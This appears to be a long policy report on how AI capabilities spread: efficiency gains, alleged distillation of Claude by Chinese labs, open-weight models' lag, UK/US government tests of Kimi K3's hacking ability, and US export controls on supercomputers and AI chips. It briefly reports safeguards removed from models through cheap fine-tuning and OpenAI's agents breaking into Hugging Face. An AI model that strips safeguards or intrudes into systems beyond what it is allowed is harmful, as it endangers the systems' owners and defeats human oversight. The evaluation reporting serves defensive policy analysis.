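Better designs, data and training methods reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated that the computing needed to match a leading 2012 image classifier had fallen 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. In a 2024 paper, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the requirement for language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, with an uncertainty range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

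These rates imply very different waits for a rival with few chips. The last column of the table is calculated for a hypothetical rival that has a tenth of the leader's computing power and learns of every improvement as soon as anyone makes it.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Computing needed after one year | Computing needed after two years | Wait for a rival with a tenth of the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
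| 1.7-fold | 59% | 35% | 4.3 years |
| 2.8-fold | 36% | 13% | 2.2 years |
| 4-fold | 25% | 6% | 1.7 years |

The estimates differ partly because image classifiers and language models improved at different speeds, and partly because the gains depend on the size of the training run. In 2025, Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements in small experiments and found that they explained less than a 10-fold gain. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than 100-fold, compared with the gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023 implied by the 2024 estimate. Much of the difference came from the switch to transformers, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of computing. A company with few chips may therefore benefit less from a new method than the company that invented it.

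None of the rates in the table can easily explain how quickly Moonshot caught up with GPT-5. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 6.6 × 10^25 operations and a score of 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points less than six months later, with under a tenth of the computing. Even if efficiency improved fourfold each year, that should have taken about 21 months. Epoch AI labels its computing estimate for GPT-5 speculative, so it may be wrong. OpenAI may also have used its computing less efficiently than it could have, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models.

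### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions to a strong model, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the trial and error that the stronger model needed to find good solutions.

In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published results showing how well one model can learn from another's answers. It trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its own R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek needed nobody's permission to use R1's answers because it owned the model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers.

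In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people linked to DeepSeek were using disguised routes to reach its models and copy their abilities. Anthropic gave more detail later that month, accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

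Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, details of the requests and information from other companies. It did not publish the records, so outsiders can't check which company was behind which account. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, no more than a busy programmer might send in a few weeks, which makes them hard to detect.

Distillation from 16 million answers can't replace the first stage of training, so the imitator still needs chips and a good model of its own. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process, the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, over 400 times as many. Distillation can help a lot in the later stages, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did, but 150,000 exchanges seem too few to explain most of DeepSeek's progress.

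DeepSeek had answered an earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on R1 along with the reviewers' questions. DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's answers, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have contained some. This reply doesn't address Anthropic's later claims. Other critics pointed out that American companies had trained on books and websites without their owners' permission. That is a fair complaint about consistency, but it doesn't settle whether the accusations are true.

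The dispute grew after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarizes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, the White House stepped up its accusations within a week and suggested sanctions or a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter defending open models, which Google and OpenAI signed a day later. By the end of the week, 235 companies had signed it.

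### Countermeasures against distillation

Anthropic said it had built systems to detect distillation campaigns, tightened its checks on new accounts and begun sharing signs of these campaigns with other AI companies. It was also working on ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. OpenAI has hidden most of its models' step-by-step reasoning since 2024, partly to protect its competitive position. Hiding it deprives rivals of some of the most useful training material, but also leaves customers with less information for checking an answer.

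Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused service to companies that are more than half owned by firms in China and other unsupported countries. This works like a country tier and has the same weakness: people can lie about who they are. When one developer blocks a group of accounts, the rival behind them may also switch to another developer's model, so sharing information between companies probably helps more than any one company's checks.

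The legal remedies are limited. @IT reports that companies complain of broken terms of service because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model. Anthropic could sue MiniMax for breach of contract, but it would have to prove who opened the accounts and then enforce a judgment in China. Sanctions would not require a lawsuit and could cut a developer off from American suppliers and customers, but they would not affect weights the developer had already published. A ban on Chinese models would mainly affect Americans who use them.

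### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the world's best model on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the open-weight model with the highest index score that day and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The gap averaged four months, compared with three in Epoch's October 2025 analysis of the period since January 2023.

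The average lag depends on how "clearly" is defined. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Requiring a higher score outright raises the average lag to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, still below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older.

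Measured in scores, the gap also looks wider than four months. It averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI gives two further reasons why its figure may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder to score well on public ones. The index also leaves out models that labs have not released.

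The developer's nationality also matters for a tier aimed at China. Epoch AI found that after 2023, Chinese models trailed American ones by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Some of the best open models in those years came from Meta, so an excluded Chinese company could download a better model than Chinese developers could build.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on hacking ability alone. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it. AISI also ran both models on a simulated attack against a company network, where GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven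 months older.

AISI estimates that open models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. That range slightly understates DeepSeek's lag. On the simulated network, its model did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it came out. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so they may be somewhat better than their results suggest.

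Later measurements don't show a steady trend. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against using one set of benchmarks for every period, because each benchmark suits the models of its time. Once the best models get nearly everything right on an old test, a weaker model can appear to have caught up.

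The fast case in the earlier leak model assumes a lag of four months, and even perfect security could not push the expected delay beyond that. If the lag is seven months, a government has more reason to spend money on guarding the copies.

### What Kimi K3 could not do

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. A week later, the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), released the joint test of K3's hacking ability that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, but far behind the best closed models.

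In the first test, ExploitBench, a model tries to turn each of 41 known Chrome flaws into a working attack. It has to reach the faulty code and crash the program, then read and change the program's memory, then take control of what the program does next. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The second test used the same simulated network that AISI had used for GLM-5.2. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

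| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 scored 32 percent overall on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, because models get credit for the earlier stages. Those stages alone are of very little use to an attacker. If a model crashes a browser 41 times but never takes it over, its average score makes it look much closer to the leaders than it is in practice.

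Long attacks widen the gap further, because one failed step can stop everything after it. In a 32-step attack, a model that succeeds at each step 93 percent of the time would finish about one attempt in ten, while a model that succeeds 98.7 percent of the time would finish about two in three. Those rates are close to the actual results for Kimi K3 and the strongest closed models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at writing attacks. This is plausible because closed models usually refuse to write working attack code, so a developer that trains on their answers would collect many examples of good programming but very few finished attacks. But there is no public record of what Moonshot used for training, and its engineers may have given hacking a low priority.

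The agencies called the test preliminary and ran only a few of their usual evaluations on Kimi K3. They ran the closed models with safeguards off, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in. The agencies still concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, badly protected company network by itself once someone gave it a foothold.

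### How long such a gap lasts

*How far behind are open models?* distinguishes between measuring past lags and predicting future ones. DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months, which shows how long that particular ability took to spread. A government deciding whether to restrict a new model needs to know how long the next ability will take to spread, which it can't yet measure. AISI likewise cautions that its figures don't predict when open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

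Part of the gap closed quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It started from security fixes that were already public but had not reached users, and each attack needed only one click from the victim. The task differs from ExploitBench, so the two results don't measure the same ability. But they show that about three months after Kimi K3's failure, full attacks on a major browser were no longer limited to closed models.

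Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, also found a fairly small gap. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, says a DeepSeek model achieved 73 percent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, while an OpenAI model reserved for approved users achieved 81 percent. In the harder break-in, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of 31 objectives and OpenAI's achieved 27. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek's.

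Meanwhile, the best closed models kept improving. On December 1, AISI reported that two of OpenAI's newest models took over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, while an older OpenAI model failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no human defenders were watching and that a configuration mistake made the attack easier. A licensing tier on closed models can therefore keep delaying access to the newest abilities even as last year's become available to everyone.

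### Whether to restrict open models

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models without offering a supervised alternative may reduce what governments can see more than it reduces the danger. People who lose access may turn to unofficial copies or to providers in countries with weaker rules. Countries without the chips to train their own models would depend more heavily on a few foreign companies. The paper proposes instead to build controls into the hardware that runs the models.

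Its evidence that users will move is indirect. It cites a survey in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or knew that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Office workers who ignore company policy are a different group from people planning an attack, and the survey provides little evidence of where either group would go if governments restricted open models. The argument is stronger on supply, because Chinese companies can continue publishing open models regardless of American rules.

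The paper also points out that closed models have some of the same weaknesses. In one experiment, researchers spent less than 20 cents to weaken an OpenAI model's safeguards by training it further on ten harmful examples, through a service OpenAI offered to customers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) replies that the provider of a closed model can notice this and cut the customer off. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses such control.

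Safety tests also lose much of their value after a model is released, because others can retrain the version the developer tested, combine it with another model or connect it to hacking tools, and nobody has to test the result. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safeguards from one of Meta's largest models for under $200. Toh and Jain would leave simple models open to everyone, require users of stronger ones to identify themselves, and keep the weights of the most capable models private.

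Open models have already helped defenders where closed ones did not. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to get help from leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, @IT reports. It instead used a GLM model from Z.ai, which would have been just as useful to an attacker.

Some evidence also suggests that a head start is useful. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on 13 large companies that received early access to Mythos. The companies disclosed about 120 percent more security flaws than expected based on a comparison with Chinese technology firms, but only about 40 percent more based on other large companies outside China. Anthropic chose the 13 companies, and they may have been about to spend more on security anyway.

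There is a good case for restricting a model that is well ahead of every open one, because publishing it can't be reversed and gives up a delay that defenders could use. If downloadable rivals are already as good, restricting the model gains very little, so there is a good case for publishing it. National rules can't settle the matter alone, since American policy does not bind a developer in Beijing. Toh and Jain propose an international standards body, but they model it on the organization that sets internet protocols, whose standards companies are free to ignore.

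### Whether open releases will continue

The short lag depends on companies continuing to give away expensive models. China's government has encouraged them so far. @IT describes open models as part of the country's plan to lead in AI by 2030, with support from a state fund worth about $8 billion. The government could reverse this policy, and it has the legal means to restrict releases. In 2020 it added personalized recommendation technology to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. But PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so Beijing had evidently not imposed a general ban on publishing leading models. It may still influence individual releases privately.

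Commercial pressure may matter sooner than new export controls. Meta, once the best-known publisher of open weights, kept its Muse Spark model closed in 2026. Moonshot attached stricter conditions to Kimi K3 than to its predecessor, and Alibaba restricted commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8-Max model while leaving a much smaller version free. @IT reports that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for business reasons. If this continues, the lag could grow even without new export controls.

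Some developers have tried to exclude whole regions through their licenses. In September 2024, Meta withheld rights to the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 from people living in the European Union and companies based there, and it did the same with Llama 4. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation. Tencent's licenses for several of its Hunyuan models exclude the European Union, Britain and South Korea.

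These licenses probably deter careful companies, since a German carmaker's lawyers are unlikely to approve a model the company has no right to use. They do little to stop anyone else, because other users soon posted converted copies of the Llama 3.2 weights that people could download without stating where they lived. Export controls are aimed mainly at the people least likely to respect a license.

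*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese researchers had adapted one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes, which its license explicitly prohibited. Meta could call the use unauthorized, but it had no way to take the model back.

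## Country tiers for computing hardware: supercomputers and AI chips

People can't copy a supercomputer or an AI chip the way they copied the weights of Meta's models, so country tiers should work better on hardware than on software, if they work at all. The United States has tried them on supercomputers, mostly in the 1980s and 1990s, and on AI chips since 2022.

### A Cray for the monsoon

In the 1980s, American and Japanese companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers, which weapons designers used to simulate nuclear explosions. The two governments agreed to coordinate their exports and revised the arrangement in 1991. A country that the United States refused therefore couldn't simply buy from Japan. Buyers outside a small group of close allies had to accept a security plan, which could include 24-hour guards, records of who used the machine and a ban on users from certain countries.

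India bought a supercomputer under country-specific conditions. It had asked for a two-processor Cray X-MP to forecast the monsoon, and in 1987 the Reagan administration offered a slower, single-processor model. India could use it only for weather and related research, and Cray's staff at the site in New Delhi helped monitor the work. The machine could also model a nuclear explosion, but the conditions had a reasonable chance of working because the monitors had to watch only one computer in one room, and it needed Cray's engineers to keep it running.

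The restrictions also encouraged India to build its own supercomputers. In 1988 the government founded a research center to do this, and in 1991 the center finished the PARAM 8000, which combined many small processors from the British company Inmos. The PARAM 10000 followed in 1998, with processors from Sun Microsystems in California and a theoretical peak of 100 billion calculations a second. India designed these machines but still bought the chips abroad. By then, most of the world's supercomputer makers were also connecting large numbers of ordinary processors, and American export rules had no good way to control that.

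### Four tiers and a moving threshold

In October 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. It set the limits in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which exporters calculated from a machine's design.

| Tier | Countries | When an exporter needed a license in 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan, Canada and most of Western Europe | Never |
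| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Poland and most of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Israel and Russia | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, above 7,000 for others |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | For nearly every computer |

The administration drew on *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study it had commissioned from Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart. *Building on the Basics* argued that a useful threshold must be higher than the performance foreign buyers can get whatever the government does, but low enough to cover the computers that important military work requires. When ordinary computers become fast enough for that work, no threshold can meet both conditions. The study estimated that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control in 1995, and that the figure would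 reach about 7,000 within two years.

How hard a computer was to control depended on how it was sold and upgraded, as well as on its speed. A manufacturer can keep track of a few huge machines, but not of thousands of office-sized servers sold through resellers. Customers could also buy a small version without a license and add processors later. Goodman and Wolcott examined this problem further in a 1998 study with Patrick Homer.

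In 1998 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the 1995 study had little evidence that exports of computers at these speeds could not be controlled, and had not examined what countries of concern would do with them. American companies and their subsidiaries still dominated the market abroad, and the machines that Russia, China and India had built were believed to be limited. GAO's criticism was fair at the time, since a product's existence doesn't prove that a weapons laboratory in Russia can get it.

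Two Russian weapons laboratories had meanwhile bought American computers. In late 1996 Silicon Graphics, a California company, sent four machines to Chelyabinsk-70 without a license, and the other laboratory, Arzamas-16, obtained IBM computers through a middleman. Russia's atomic energy minister announced the purchases in January 1997. An exporter could legally send many such computers to a civilian buyer in Russia without a license, so the control depended on the seller's judgment about who the buyer was. IBM's Russian subsidiary pleaded guilty in 1998 and paid $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics paid about $1.2 million in 2003, when the computers were already obsolete.

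After the sales, Congress required companies to notify the government before sending Tier 3 countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS, and told officials to visit the machines after delivery. But visits need the host country's consent. China refused them until 1998 and then accepted only some.

The threshold had become a bigger problem than the dishonest buyers. In 1999 Apple ran advertisements boasting that export rules treated its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer. The government kept raising the limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3, from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

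Raising the limit did not address clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that share a task. In 1998 physicists at Los Alamos linked 70 commercially available computers for about $150,000 and built a machine that ranked among the world's 500 fastest. Sixteen computers of 2,000 MTOPS each have a nominal total of 32,000 MTOPS, more than four times the limit for a civilian buyer in China at the time. Clusters lose time passing data between machines, so they suit some problems better than others. In December 2000 GAO judged the control system ineffective because it was based on the performance of individual computers and didn't account for what a buyer could do by linking them.

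### Quotas for AI chips

An excluded country can't replace AI chips by linking office computers, because training an advanced model that way would take far too long. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. The United States restricted sales of the most advanced of these chips to China in October 2022. Officials tightened the limits a year later because Nvidia and others had designed chips that fell just below them, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

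The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 avoided the mistake GAO had found in the supercomputer controls by counting the total computing power sent to each country. It measured that power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. The rule covered chips rated at 4,800 TPP or more. The Vanguard USA equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or 16,000 TPP each. The limits in the table come from ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, and the chip figures use the 16,000 TPP conversion.

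| Provision | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Quota for a country in the middle group, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,000 |
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Approved data center company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company by 2027 | 5.06 billion | 317,000 |

BIS would have presumed approval for a middle-group country until it used up its quota, then presumed denial. Because the quota was measured in TPP, it would have covered fewer chips as they improved. Nvidia's newer B200 is rated at about 36,000 TPP, so the same quota would have covered only about 22,000 B200s. Every country in the group had the same quota regardless of size, so India would have had about one H100 for every 29,000 people. ArentFox Schiff, a law firm, predicted a "compliance nightmare" from treating India like the Solomon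 Islands.

The small-order exception let a university or hospital buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license, and the White House said these purchases would not count toward the country's quota. If thirty companies in Malaysia each bought the maximum, they would receive about 50,000 chips in a year, as many as the country's three-year quota. The cap covered each buyer's purchases from all sellers combined, so a buyer couldn't exceed it by splitting an order among sellers. But someone could exceed it by buying through thirty shell companies, and could then put all the chips in one building.

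Larger purchases were supposed to go through approved data centers. A company headquartered in the middle group could apply for approval in one country, with a limit that rose every quarter. By 2027, one approved company could hold more than six times its country's ordinary quota. Companies from the United States and its 18 partners could seek approval to build almost anywhere outside Macau and Country Group D:5. However, the White House said they could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing in any one country outside the first group.

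These limits would have applied to something BIS could count, unlike its control on model weights. They also gave friendly governments a reason to negotiate, since a country could double its quota by giving security assurances. The Trump administration dropped the quotas but continued to negotiate with other governments.

### Deals with the Gulf states

In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to the AI companies G42, in the UAE, and Humain, in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), one company's allowance was larger than the quota the January 2025 rule had set for a whole country. Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military* quotes a letter from Representative Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, who valued the sales at about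 $1 billion in total. They objected because of both countries' human rights records and close relations with China.

The UAE's chips took about six months to arrive. According to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026), the country's ambassador announced the first delivery on May 8, 2026, and said more were on the way. He gave no number. The approval depended on security assurances and a "Regulated Technology Environment" overseen jointly with the United States, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). The public evidence for Saudi Arabia is mainly of approvals, so it is hard to say how much of the Saudi allowance the company has received.

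When BIS promoted the UAE in July 2026, it exempted only government agencies and approved companies from the license requirement for AI chips. Two of those companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, are approved for only 270 days, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026). To stay approved after that, they must become "U.S. companies" or win a case-by-case review. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) gives the expiry date as April 6, 2027.

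The short approval gives Washington strong leverage over the two companies while they are still buying chips. That leverage is much weaker once they have them, because the chips in Abu Dhabi would keep working after the approval expired. India's Cray needed its manufacturer's engineers on site, whereas a data center can run Nvidia chips for years with its own staff, although it would eventually need spare parts and software updates.

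Bilateral terms also reflect what the other country offers. Khaleej Times reports that the UAE has committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. A poorer country with better security could not make that offer. The deals may still protect the chips well, but an outsider can't tell from the approval alone whether BIS granted it because of the security safeguards or the investment.

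### Licensed chips that Beijing held back

China was in the lowest tier under every version of these rules, but in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is older than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars Nvidia from selling to China. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips.

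Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the terms. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, which faced a 25 percent tariff when they entered the country for this purpose. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026), and the exporter had to show that the sale would not reduce production capacity available to Americans.

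In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published data on license applications from December 2025 through May 2026. Chip companies had asked to send China 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved 879,868 (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). If all the approved chips were H200s, they would amount to almost 18 times what the January 2025 rule would have allowed India in three years.

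Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports approvals for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military: 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together they account for about 31 percent of the approved chips. The Pentagon's list doesn't by itself bar such sales, but the required customer screening is hard to take seriously when the customers are already on that list.

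Very few of the approved chips had arrived by the summer. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports of H200s had been "minimal", according to Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters. Several of the largest orders in the committee's data were still labeled "not shipped". Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, for the quarter ending October 25. That was about 2 percent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China.

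At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy about 96,000 chips, or 11 percent of the number approved. Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not let them into the mainland. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 each. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of the chips in Hong Kong as sold, or the estimate of 600,000 may be too high. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 chips.

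The American limit on quantity never had much effect because China's own government held back the chips. It wanted companies to use Chinese ones. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

### How many chips are diverted

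Chip diversion is easier to measure than a software leak because each chip is a physical object with a serial number, but the quality of the evidence still varies widely. Prosecutors can prove only the diversion they find, so researchers have to estimate the rest to get a total.

The best-known estimate comes from a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They judged that smugglers probably brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to rely on news reports, market prices and interviews with traders, many of whom had reasons to exaggerate or conceal their sales. A government that used only the median would be far too confident about how many chips were smuggled.

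| Evidence | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Houston case, October 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s exported or nearly exported | A company and its owner pleaded guilty |
| Florida case, November 2025 | 400 A100s delivered to China, with further shipments intercepted | Prosecutors' figures |
| Super Micro case, March 2026 | About $510 million of servers in a few weeks of 2025 | Allegation in an indictment |
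| Nvidia rack in Shanghai, November 2026 | One rack of 72 chips | Manufacturer confirms it licensed the rack for Malaysia; route to China unconfirmed |
| Center for a New American Security | 140,000 chips in 2024, and possibly 10,000 or several hundred thousand | Estimate |

If each chip cost about $30,000, the Houston case involved about 5,300 chips, including some that investigators seized before export. Adding the Florida chips still leaves the total below the low end of the 2025 estimate. This doesn't refute the estimate, because court cases cover only smugglers who were caught. In 2025 BIS had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia.

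The March 2026 case suggests how a much larger operation could pass an ordinary inspection. Prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro, a California server manufacturer, alleging that they sold servers through a company in Southeast Asia and used dummy machines to deceive inspectors. News' *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (2026) reports that, according to a US indictment, people used hair dryers to move serial-number labels from genuine servers to fakes. An inspector who only compared labels with an invoice would have concluded that every machine was there.

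Nvidia's former chief executive Jensen Huang had long said there was no evidence of smuggling, and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighed nearly 1.8 metric tons. In November 2026, one of these systems turned up in Shanghai, at a site that reports linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, said the rack was a sample it had sent to Malaysia under license in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). If that account is right, the license did not keep even a machine of this size in Malaysia.

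Megaspeed, which runs data centers in Malaysia, may be a much larger case of chip diversion to China, though it denies diverting any chips there. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Megaspeed bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years, while Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts its deals with Nvidia at $12 billion. Neither figure shows how many chips, if any, went to China, because a company can spend billions of dollars on chips for data centers it actually runs.

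American and Singaporean officials had known about the concerns for some time. Singapore began investigating Megaspeed and others in February 2025, and an on-site inspection followed in June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. BIS added it to the Entity List 17 months later, in November 2026. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) found that BIS had added no one to the list in the first half of that year.

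Nvidia recorded 22 percent of its revenue in Singapore in 2025, but customers there used only about 1 percent of the chips. Smuggling could account for some of the gap. But Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia, Both Pledge Compliance* reports that, according to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, most of the chips never enter the country because buyers pay for them there and have them sent elsewhere. The gap can't serve as an estimate of diversion because it partly reflects where sales are recorded.

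### Five countries on a new list

For more than two years, companies in Singapore and Malaysia could buy advanced AI chips for their data centers without a license, provided they had no Chinese parent. BIS ended this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license to send these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries.

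The rule uses an unusual term for AI, "Super Intelligence (SI)", so its "SI models" are ordinary AI models, not superhuman ones. BIS (2026) used the same term in its announcement, which credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States doesn't need a license to receive chips in the five countries, as long as the exporter files monthly reports. If an American cloud company and a Malaysian one each wanted 5,000 chips for neighboring buildings in Johor, the American company could receive them once the paperwork was in order, while the Malaysian company would have to wait for BIS to decide. BIS will consider how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls and how closely it cooperates with American investigators, according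 to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*.

The security argument for this difference is that American authorities can search an American company's offices, examine its books and prosecute its managers. But the people charged in the Houston and Super Micro cases were largely connected to American businesses, so a company's being American is weak evidence that it is honest. The exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors, as the 2025 rule on model weights did.

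Under separate terms for the UAE, BIS will presume approval when a recipient there does need a license, according to A&O Shearman. It does not presume approval for the five listed countries. BIS also abolished the small-order exception and the approved data center program of January 2025, so a Malaysian university can no longer expect to buy a modest number of chips without applying for a license.

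Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes another tier, for chip designers. Factories now need a license to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer meets conditions based partly on its country. Designers headquartered in Israel can't qualify through those conditions, so this tier treats Israel, a close American ally, less favorably than many countries that don't design chips.

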